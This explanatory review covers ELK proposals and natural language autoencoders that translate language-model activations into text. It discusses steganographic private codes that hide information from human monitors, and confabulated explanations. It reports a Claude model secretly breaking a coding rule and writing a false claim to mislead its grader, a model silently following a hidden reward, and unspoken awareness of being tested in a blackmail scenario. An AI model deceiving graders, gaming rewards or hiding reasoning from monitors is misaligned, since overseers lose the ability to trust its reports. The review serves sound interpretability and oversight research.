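The earlier copy has to stay fixed while model 1 trains, because otherwise model 1 could reduce its loss by making its own code more probable. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes the same problem with a speaker model that writes summaries for a listener model. The researchers wanted to penalise surprising text, and they measured surprise with the listener because using the speaker they were training risked "moving the goal post". They also predicted that limiting length alone would produce text with the small words missing. The length penalties in these proposals could have the same effect.

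Cunningham expects hidden content to be hard to keep out. The parts of the network that produced a code could survive the penalty, and the code might return quickly once training went back to rewarding informative notes. Applying both kinds of training at once, with regular updates to the saved copies, might help. Another risk is that the two models could find the same "natural" way to hide something. Cunningham suggested testing the idea on networks that compress pictures of faces, where each number is supposed to stand for one feature, such as the angle of the face, but may carry other information.

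A more basic limitation is that the penalty can't detect a falsehood that both models would write. If both are human simulators, they will both write that the diamond is safe, and the loss will be low. Only the forecasting task pushes them to write anything else, and it doesn't do so in the scene with the flawless screen.

### Handing work to a model of human reasoning

A third design gives the predictor a helper that reasons in human concepts. In the version the Alignment Research Center describes, the predictor works for a while, then the reporter translates its state into the terms of a person's model of the world. A "human-inference-engine", an AI that draws conclusions within that model, continues the reasoning. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor uses it to finish the forecast.

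An honest translation could save the predictor some work, because once the predictor has established that the screen is loose and a robber is near the door, the helper can work out what people in the room are likely to do next. Human simulation saves it no work, because the predictor has to do the person's reasoning itself to find out what the person would believe.

Alex Turner works out the details in *ELK Proposal*. Out of 100 steps of computation, the predictor might run the first 40, a frozen model that imitates a human the next 30, and the predictor the last 30. An encoder translates from the predictor into the human model, and a decoder translates back. After the last step, the encoder translates into the human model again, and the reporter answers questions by reading that model's beliefs.

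An encoder could cheat by translating honestly during the work and switching to human simulation when the questions come. Turner proposes randomizing when the handover happens and how long the human model runs, so the encoder can't predict whether the next step is more work or a question. An encoder that always simulates the human would waste the human model's share of the time and make worse forecasts.

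The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is that honesty may not be the predictor's best way to get useful work out of the helper. Suppose the predictor needs to multiply two large tables of numbers. It can describe a room where a computer is multiplying those tables and the result decides whether a door opens. To predict what the door will do, the helper has to do the multiplication, and the predictor then reads off the product. Every sentence is readable and the scene makes sense, but it has almost nothing to do with the vault. If the predictor could get any calculation done this way, and the helper spent nearly all its effort on such calculations, this would be close to the best possible use of the helper.

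Questions with known answers could expose this, since the human model's beliefs would be wrong even in simple scenes. Turner credits Leo Gao with a way around such questions, in which the encoder simulates a person, writes the expected answers into the part of the human model that the questions concern, and uses the rest as storage for its own calculations. As with the complexity penalty, a more sophisticated predictor probably makes this easier than honest translation.

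Evan Hubinger found a less contrived counterexample. The encoder computes accurate pictures of what extra, imaginary cameras in the room would show and passes them to the human model. In every training scene, these pictures are about as useful to the human model as a direct translation. But if the tampering would also hide the loss from the imaginary cameras, the human model will answer that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor contains the information that it's gone. This case seems more worrying because the encoder would answer the training questions correctly without any special trick. Turner accepts that the counterexample defeats the design and estimates a 90% chance that every simple version has at least one counterexample.

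### The cost of using human concepts

All three designs change the predictor itself, which could make it worse at forecasting. If training a reporter takes a tenth as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's compute adds little to the total. Making the predictor reason in human concepts could take far more compute if there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that its most efficient concepts have no human equivalent. A developer who cared only about performance would then use a predictor without the restriction.

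Krakovna, Varma and Kumar reply that little may be lost if a high-level summary is enough for a good forecast, for example when the question is whether the diamond is in the room and the answer is "yes". That could be true of a forecast about who ends up with the diamond. A detailed video needs much more information, and a penalty on long answers makes that information harder to supply.

Cunningham worries that the notes might lose so much information that the system would perform poorly when using them. Its behaviour with notes would then be poor evidence of what it does without them. One suggestion is to add a few "free bits" that aren't language. The system should use them for the most important things it can't put into words, and researchers could concentrate on finding out what they mean. The channel would no longer be fully readable, but people would know which part was unreadable.

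Turner's answer is to use the human model only in training. At worst, the predictor can ignore the human model's output and lose only the time it gave that model. After training, the predictor can do all the forecasting itself and use the encoder once at the end, for the questions. This removes the ongoing overhead, but training may already have pushed the predictor towards ways of reasoning that are easier to translate but less powerful. *ELK Proposal* does not settle how large this effect is.

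Experiments on simpler systems give some idea of how much accuracy this approach loses. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) had one language model summarise a student's past answers and a second predict the student's later answers from the summary alone. They tested seven models on two sets of students, one simulated and one real. In nine of the fourteen comparisons, predictions from the summary were either more accurate than direct predictions from the full record or at most two percentage points less accurate. In the other five, they were three to seven points less accurate. The loss shrank when the summaries could be longer.

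They also trained a summariser by rewarding it for the second model's accuracy, much the same incentive as in the ELK designs. After training, its summaries described the simulated students' skills more accurately, but it didn't get significantly better at detecting their specific misconceptions, such as always failing when a 6 appears in the sum. So rewarding a model for useful text can make the text more accurate even though it still omits facts that matter. The task also has little ontology mismatch, because school arithmetic already uses human concepts.

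The effect on accuracy varies more for images. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) classified images from written captions with the class names removed. Accuracy was 76.9% on bird species and 84.2% on flowers, while the best systems with access to image features reached 86.7% and 99.2%. On food, captions did slightly better than those systems, at 93.7% against 92.6%. These comparisons are rough because the systems used different underlying models.

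Cagliyan and colleagues kept the caption writer fixed while they trained the classifier, so the two couldn't develop a code together. The ELK designs can't easily do the same, because they train the writer on the reader's success. That training is meant to make the writer translate its knowledge, but it can also teach it a code. Keeping the writer fixed avoids training it to hide information, but also means it isn't trained to report what it knows.

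The smallest loss of performance comes from a design that still lets the model use information people can't read. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before it chooses its words, the model rewrites its activations as a sum of three parts: labelled concepts from a library of more than 33,000, a much larger set of concepts without labels, and a remainder. The design doesn't restrict how the earlier layers compute.

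Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models, the penalty for adding the concepts didn't grow with scale. The concepts accounted for about 88% of the size of the contributions to Steerling-8B's predictions, and the remainder accounted for the other 12%. But the 88% includes the concepts without labels, so the share that a person could read is smaller by an amount the figure doesn't show.

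## Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) leave the model under study unchanged and train two other models, one to turn its activations into text and one to turn the text back into activations. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed form, which here is English text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Claude, a family of language models made by their employer, Anthropic.

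The researchers wanted to find things that Claude represents internally but doesn't say. In one example, Anthropic told a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, to complete a coding task without using macros (named shortcuts for longer pieces of code). The model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it hadn't. The text that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced from the model's activations described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. The model's own writing didn't mention any intent to mislead.

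### The round trip

Researchers give the target, the model they want to understand, some text to read. They copy its activation at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word). Two more models then process the activation:

1. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes an explanation made up of a few short passages, up to about 500 tokens in all.
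2. The reconstructor, a copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads the explanation and nothing else. It turns the text into a guess at the original activation.

Let *h* be the activation, *e* the explanation and *R(e)* the reconstructor's guess. The loss is the average squared distance between the guess and the original:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R(e)*‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

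FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

FVE doesn't measure how much a reader learns from the text. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the explanations contained information that the researchers expected to find. (The comparison is a loose one, because the target models differ too.)

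### How the two models learn

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It takes an explanation as input and predicts the activation, and each training step moves its prediction closer to the true activation.

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because nobody knows the right explanation of an activation. Its reward is −‖*h* − *R(e)*‖². In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If four explanations led to errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, training would make the first more likely, the last less likely, and leave the other two about as likely as before.

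Both updates use the same batch of explanations. The verbalizer's update holds the reconstructor fixed and uses it to score the explanations, while the reconstructor's update treats the explanations as fixed inputs. But over thousands of steps each model adapts to the other, so they could develop a private code.

This process can't start with two fresh copies of the target, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. It reads passages cut off at a random point and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. This stage alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3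 to 0.4.

Claude Opus 4.5 never receives the activations. It guesses from the text what a language model would be "thinking about", and the researchers admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness". In the terms of ELK, the summaries contain what a well-informed onlooker would expect to find. So the first stage trains something close to a human simulator, with Claude in place of the human, and anything the onlooker doesn't know has to enter during reinforcement learning. (Other researchers have since tried starting from false summaries.)

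During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer also pays a penalty for drifting from the way it wrote after the first stage. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe this as a Kullback–Leibler penalty, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If *V(e | h)* is the probability that the current verbalizer writes explanation *e*, and *V₀(e | h)* is the probability that the saved copy would have written it, the penalty grows with

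KL = average of [ln *V(e | h)* − ln *V₀(e | h)*]

over the explanations that the current verbalizer writes. Cunningham's penalty on notes also used a saved copy, but that copy might already have had a code. This one has learned only from Claude's summaries and has never earned a reward for reconstruction, so it has had no reason to develop one.

The penalty helps keep the text readable, but it does much less to keep it true. Suppose that, for some activation, the saved copy spreads its probability equally over 1,024 stories and the current verbalizer always produces the same one. The penalty is ln 1,024, or about 6.9, whether the activation supports that story or the story is only a signal to the reconstructor. A true story gets a smaller penalty than a false one only if the saved copy already gave it a higher probability.

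### The same reward as in 2022

An NLA's reward is almost the same as the reward in the most popular idea from the Alignment Research Center's contest, with the verbalizer as the reporter and the reconstructor as the second model.

The match extends to the mathematics. In the letters used here, the contest reward is log₂ *q(h | e)* − log₂ *q(h)*. Suppose the second model spreads its guesses in a bell curve of fixed width *σ*. The curve centres on *R(e)* when the model has the text and on the average activation when it doesn't. The average reward is then

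FVE × (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²) / (2*σ*² ln 2)

The FVE is the only term in this expression that depends on the two trained models, so raising it is equivalent to raising the contest reward.

| | Contest entries, 2022 | Natural language autoencoders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text about the activations | Answers to people's questions | A free description |
| What ties words to their ordinary meaning | Questions that people can answer reliably | Claude's summaries and the penalty for drift |
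| What the second model knows besides the text | In some versions, the video | Nothing |
| Aim | Honest answers whatever training produces inside the network | Leads for people to check by other methods |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their method as a tool for interpreting activations, not as an answer to ARC's problem, though they use ARC's phrase when they suggest that NLA training was "eliciting the latent knowledge" of a model with a planted objective. They state that nothing in the loss forces an explanation to be readable or even related to the activation's content. In their acknowledgements, they also mention a 2023 proposal for a similar architecture, the "Consistency Lens", by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on turning the SmartVault into code.

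Because the verbalizer isn't answering fixed questions, its explanations can include things nobody thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language well before the model began writing in it, as if the model had taken the user for a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language. They argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an answer to a question about Russian, because the question would suggest the answer.

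The drawback is that the verbalizer may leave out things people care about, because omitting a fact that barely changes the activation barely changes the reward. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* gives some evidence that this happens. Every test score improved in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for dating old books and for identifying the method behind a mathematical answer. The researchers suggest that details that help reconstruction may have displaced details that help a reader.

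The reconstructor also doesn't receive the target's input text, so the verbalizer can get much of its reward by describing that text, which anyone can look up.

### Chalnev's independent version

Slava Chalnev, working independently, encountered this problem in a closely related system. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a writer and a reader trained on activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B. Chalnev first trained the writer on questions with known answers and on predicting nearby tokens, rather than on summaries by Claude. The writer's penalty measured drift from the original Qwen model.

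The writer's descriptions usually identified the activations they came from. Chalnev turned 1,000 activations into text and back, and the original nearest to each result was the right one 95.7% of the time. But the descriptions often had the right structure and the wrong details. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

Chalnev also tested sums with two-digit answers. The descriptions didn't give the exact answer to any of 50 sums, but a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, got the first digit right every time. The activations therefore contained information that the descriptions left out.

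A correct answer in the text wouldn't have shown that the target had solved the arithmetic problem either, because the writer could have recovered the problem from the activation and solved it while writing. Chalnev concludes that the outputs are "usually guesses about the context surrounding the activation". That conclusion is reasonable for this system, but the system was an early attempt with a small model and 128 tokens of text.

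### Tests for hidden content

The breaker's main objection to the contest entries was steganography, which is also a concern here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it by rewriting explanations without changing their meaning and giving the new versions to the reconstructor. If the verbalizer were hiding information in its choice or order of words, rewriting would destroy it and the FVE would fall sharply.

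Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French each reduced the FVE only slightly, and these drops didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims to make the text coherent reduced the FVE substantially, as did condensing the text to two or three sentences. The researchers don't count these larger drops as clear signs of steganography, because both changes remove some of the overt content, which should make reconstruction worse even without steganography. They found "little evidence of steganography" overall.

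Like the Synonymizer from the contest, these tests can expose a code in the phrasing but not one in false statements. If an invented name gave the reconstructor information about the activation, the French version would still contain that name. The coherence rewrite might remove some of these false statements, but it also removes other information, so the large drop it causes is ambiguous.

Such codes arise in small artificial systems. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, the target models read stories and market reports built from templates, so the experimenter knew what each activation could contain. All five pairs of verbalizer and reconstructor that went through standard training developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on a false detail. To test whether each pair's wording was a private convention, the experimenter swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained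 with that verbalizer. In the coded positions, the share of details that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true details still mattered. One code used a detail that the target hadn't yet read, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

A high score can't rule out such conventions, as Denamganaï (2026) proves by example in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If a verbalizer swaps "safe" and "gone" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing the activation, every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a person who reads "the diamond is safe" believes the opposite of the truth. Denamganaï tested released NLAs for two open models and found signs of private conventions in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

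Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimisation would likely produce steganography eventually, though they haven't observed it in their runs. In early experiments without the starting summaries, the text in some runs became garbled while the FVE rose. Even with the summaries, the quality of the writing declined steadily during training. A rising FVE therefore doesn't show that the text is still readable, so someone has to keep testing the text itself.

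A verbalizer could also achieve a low loss by copying the text that the target was reading. It can't copy all of it, because an explanation must be shorter than 500 tokens and the training activations came from longer passages. But the explanations sometimes quote whole sentences.

### Fluent text with false details

The more common fault in current NLAs is confabulation. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the false claim that the text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Most of the false claims were like this one, related to the text but wrong in the details.

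To measure how common such errors are, the researchers ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller Claude model split the explanations into checkable claims and judged each one against the text. Claims about themes were accurate about 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named people and other entities and 24% for finer details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

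Claims that an NLA repeats across nearby tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers found this by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how many of the earlier explanations repeated a claim from the final one. They therefore advise readers to look for recurring themes and to be suspicious of details that appear only once. This advice suits facts that the target model represents across several tokens, but it would lead readers to doubt a true fact that the model represents at only one.

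The reconstructor might also help check claims. The researchers deleted one claim at a time from an explanation and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

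Šekrst and Geld argue from the second pattern that the reconstructor responds to how accurately a claim's wording points to the right region of activations, not to whether the claim is true. A near miss points to roughly the right region, so it does better than a wild invention. If the reconstructor were testing for truth, a near miss should do no better. True claims usually point there most accurately, so they usually do best. This explanation fits the results well and helps explain why more training didn't reduce confabulation.

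*Train the Model, Not the Reader* audited a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing individual claims in its explanations with false alternatives. Reconstruction scored 0.84 overall, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference when changed. The true share is probably higher, because the method isn't sensitive. In a control, a related test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when the experimenter masked the content words. The score in this system seems to depend on the gist of the explanation, so a high score may not be enough to confirm a particular fact.

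Denamganaï tested how much a reader could learn from the explanations by having a language model judge choose the true account of a conversation from fluent alternatives, each with one or two details changed. Scores were scaled so that guessing earned 0% and perfect choice earned 100%. With the NLA's explanation, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. When the alternatives described entirely different conversations, judges using the Qwen explanations scored 58% to 74%. A reader could therefore use the explanations to identify which conversation an activation came from, but seldom to learn exactly what happened in it.

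Directly rewarding accuracy reduces false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a language model judged the explanations during the last 50 rounds of training, rewarding claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalising those that were verifiably false. Claims that could be compared with the text became substantially more accurate, with little harm to most other scores. The researchers saved this reward for the end because, when they applied it throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague, hedged text.

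As with the baseline strategy for the SmartVault, the hope is that accuracy on claims the judge can check will carry over to claims it can't, in this case those about the target's reasoning, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Editing an explanation to change the model's behaviour

Claims about a model's reasoning need a different kind of test. One option is to change the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a prompt that asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The instructions before it included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always chose an odd number when the line was absent, but when it was present the model almost always chose an even one and never mentioned the reward.

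The NLA's explanations did mention it. At the token that ended the line of code, they described even numbers as rewarded. The researchers edited these explanations so that even numbers incurred a penalty, and gave both versions to the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions is a vector that should represent the edit:

Δ = *R*(edited explanation) − *R*(original explanation)

The researchers averaged Δ over five explanations of the same token, scaled it, and added it to the model's activation at that token only. Adding a vector to a running model this way is called steering. The model then chose odd numbers much more often than it did without steering, and more often than it did with a random vector. It still always answered with a number, so the change hadn't simply broken it.

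The number experiment is stronger evidence than another edit, which changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation of an unfinished couplet. That edit made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, but the vector might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In the number experiment, the edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the model had to connect the penalty to its choice.

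The researchers conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about what earns a reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a written instruction that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

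The experiment seems to support only the weaker reading. That is still more than a reconstruction score shows, because changing the text changed the model's behaviour as predicted. However, the model's behaviour in this set-up depends on small details of the prompt and didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The largest study of NLAs in use concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, which makes the result misleading. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning in the example the researchers show never mentions a test. But the NLA's explanation included the phrase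 "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can check such a statement against the model's actual belief, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief and observed whether the NLA's output changed accordingly. Running an NLA on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, so they ran it on 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as "aware" if an automatic grader flagged at least one of the 50 explanations. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the automatic grader agreed with them 97% of the time.

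They used three manipulations:

- **Tests against real use.** The researchers compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts from real use. Among the controls, 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's own use of its coding assistant counted as aware, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. Ten of the 16 evaluations exceeded 5%. In seven of those ten, the model never once wrote that it suspected a test.
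- **Steering.** They computed vectors from the difference between a prompt stating that the model is undergoing testing and a similar prompt that doesn't. Adding these vectors raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting them lowered it.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the questions in 11 evaluations to resemble requests from real users. For instance, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

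*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's own summary, reports that the NLA indicated awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% for conversations from Claude's public website whose users had agreed to let them be used in training.

The 26% and 16% rates depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, because one flagged explanation is enough to count a transcript as aware. Suppose the grader flags each explanation with a probability of 0.5%, independently of the others. A transcript with 50 sampled tokens then counts as aware with probability 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. For the same model, the figure would be 5% with 10 tokens and 63% with 200. The rates therefore don't measure how often the model believes it's in a test.

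The measure can also miss awareness that the model states outright. In the blackmail test, the written reasoning showed awareness more often than the NLA did. The relevant remarks take up a small part of a long response, so a random sample of 50 tokens often leaves them out. Even the explanations of neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore claim only that the measure and the belief move in the same direction. They recommend using it to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes something.

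Even the direction can be interpreted another way. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formats would respond to all three manipulations in the same way as a belief about being tested. Some of the flagged explanations fit their suggestion, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which might describe only recognition of a familiar kind of problem.

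The steering results have another weakness as evidence about naturally occurring beliefs. The researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may have just described what they added. The comparison with real use doesn't have this problem, and the low rate among the controls makes it the most convincing of the three.

Asking the model whether it thinks it's in a test would take far fewer resources, but the researchers see two disadvantages. The model could work out the answer when asked, even if it hadn't thought about it before, and a deceptive model could lie. The researchers suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even when the target wouldn't, because the verbalizer is rewarded for describing the activation. The same hope motivated the contest entries, and the researchers present it only as a possibility.

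### Checks against a known answer

Researchers can check some claims about a model's processing by running the model again. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a misleading hint and the model gives the answer the hint suggests. If the model gives a different answer without the hint, the hint changed its answer. Two groups used this method to test whether NLA explanations reveal the cause of an answer.

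In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B read 30 questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. A judge then read the autoencoder's explanation of the activation at the last square and had to decide whether this hint had influenced a wrong answer. The judge's accuracy improved early in training, but neither more training nor changes to the autoencoder's design raised it further. One explanation the researchers offer is that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

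Denamganaï's version of the test counts against that explanation, at least for other models. A probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B could detect whether a hint had caused the answer. The NLA explanations of the same activations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information the probe had detected.

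## Training a text channel that starts from false explanations

The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. If its later explanations depend entirely on those guesses, people could learn as much by asking Claude directly. In the summer of 2026, researchers tested this by changing the guesses and retraining the autoencoder.

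They used Anthropic's released training code and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on 20,000 web documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000 and limited explanations to 150 tokens. Reinforcement learning lasted about 780 steps. Only Claude's instructions differed between runs. With the ordinary instructions, the autoencoder reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70, a little below the 0.75 that Anthropic got with more data.

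### Carthage

In the mildest version, each of Claude's explanations ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato the Elder. The researchers wanted a view that nobody holds today, because a critic could argue that Qwen might really have a more ordinary preference, such as a love of seafood. Before reinforcement learning, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with the Carthage sentence, but the sentence disappeared completely within 100 steps.

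The researchers then told Claude to work a love of Carthage into the explanations so that it would be hard to remove. For instance, Claude compared the momentum of an unfinished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 training steps, 9% of the verbalizer's explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, and neither showed any affection for it.

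According to the researchers, these additions used up tokens without helping the reconstructor. A sentence that appears in every explanation carries no information about any particular activation. The penalty for drifting from the starting style should have favoured keeping it, so the gain from dropping it must have outweighed the penalty. This is reassuring about irrelevant quirks in Claude's guesses, but a bias that varied with the text might last longer, because the reconstructor could use it.

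### False explanations

In the main experiment, Claude had to identify the important features of a text and then write something related to them but entirely false. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century, and that "wheat" ended a digression about Japanese pottery. Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, so its explanations were not completely false.

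The researchers measured accuracy by running the trained verbalizers on 1,000 texts from outside the training set. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored each claim against the text, from 0 (false or nonsensical) to 1 (fully true), with generous partial credit. It skipped claims it couldn't check. The researchers call a claim that fits the text "plausible" instead of "true", because nobody knows what a true account of Qwen's computation would be.

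| | Start from Claude's best guesses | Start from false statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's own explanations, before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the full round trip, at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims, before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims, at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Starting from false explanations was a large handicap at first. Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of that handicap without making the text accurate. The gap in plausibility between the two runs shrank from about 21 percentage points to about 7, but about 96% of that change came from the ordinary run getting worse. The run that started from false explanations improved only slightly, and not steadily.

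The two verbalizers' final explanations resembled each other. One test passage described following a squat-machine set with "manual resistance" and stopped mid-word at "exer". The ordinary verbalizer described marketing for the rehabilitation of elderly people, and the false-start verbalizer described a book about exercise. Both correctly reported "exer", but both also quoted phrases that weren't in the passage.

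Together with the Carthage results, this suggests that the reward discourages wasted space strongly but false text only weakly. A false statement uses no more tokens than a true one, and if it helps the reconstructor equally well, the reward does not push the verbalizer to change it.

### Useful to a second model, or true

Text is useful to the reconstructor if it narrows down which activation it came from, whether or not what it says is true. For example, suppose a passage is equally likely to be about any of eight subjects, four animals and four dishes, and the verbalizer names one of them. If the reconstructor has learned how the verbalizer names subjects, the text gives it log₂ 8 − log₂ n bits of information, where n is the number of subjects that remain possible.

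| What the verbalizer names | Bits for the reconstructor | What a trusting person learns |
|---|---|---|
| The right subject | 3 | The subject |
| A wrong subject, always the same one for each right one | 3 | Nothing true about the subject, unless the swap stays within its group |
| A random wrong subject from the right group | 1.4 | The right group, with a wrong subject |
| A random wrong subject from all eight | 0.2 | Almost nothing |

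The reward discourages random falsehoods, because they are nearly useless to the reconstructor, but it doesn't discourage systematic ones. The third row is the most charitable interpretation of current NLAs, and it fits Anthropic's advice to read explanations for their themes.

Reconstruction may also fail to test claims about a model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two parts, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words in the first part may be enough to locate the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of the activation's purpose, would make the reconstruction little or no worse. An auditor would mostly want to know whether the second part is right.

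Denamganaï cites the false-start experiment as evidence that reconstruction quality and usefulness to a human monitor can diverge. He also quotes an evaluation that found that nearly every NLA explanation contained at least one claim contradicted by the context. Its researchers concluded that if the claims people can check are largely false, people should put little trust in the claims they can't check. That seems like the right default, though explanations could be more or less accurate about a model's reasoning than about a text.

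### What carries the information

The researchers offer two explanations for how text with so few plausible claims can produce an FVE of 0.68. One is that a few true fragments, above all the final token, account for most of the score. The activation comes from that token's position, and the starting instructions written by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues require the last feature in every summary to describe the end of the text. Even the false summaries usually quoted the ending correctly.

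There is good evidence that this part of an explanation matters. Earlier work found that deleting the last of an explanation's three paragraphs ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affected it. In the false-start experiments, an autoencoder trained on only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary summaries reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 steps.

The judge's score could easily miss such fragments. If one of an explanation's five claims earned half credit for quoting the final token correctly and the other four earned nothing, the average would be 10%. The average in the false-start run was 0.7%. So if most of that run's explanations got the token right, as the published example does, the judge gave almost no credit for a correct quotation inside a false claim.

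*nla thought anchors* reports the conflicting result that the first sentence of an explanation matters most for reconstruction. It studied how often explanations contained the model's answer to a problem, so the location of the important information may depend on the kind of activation.

The other explanation is that Claude's false statements vary with the input in a way the reconstructor can learn. They might share the text's general theme. Or they might depend on the text in ways no reader would notice, as in subliminal learning, where a model told to prefer a certain animal also prefers certain numbers, and a second model trained on those number preferences comes to prefer the animal too.

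*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a similar case from its artificial stories. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at the market with a mirror but still scored 0.94 out of 1 for reconstruction. Changing her name, which the explanation had right, lowered the score by 0.01. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered it by about 0.1 each, so the reconstruction depended more on the false details than on the true one.

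*fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* comes close to testing this on ordinary text. Its author trained an NLA on a larger model, Qwen 3.6-27B. A judge found about 90% of the specific claims in the NLA's explanations unsupported. Swapping the names, numbers and quotations for others of the same type lowered the FVE from about 0.41 by an average of 0.219. Rewriting the topics and style but keeping those details lowered it by only 0.072. The author concludes that false details carry most of the information.

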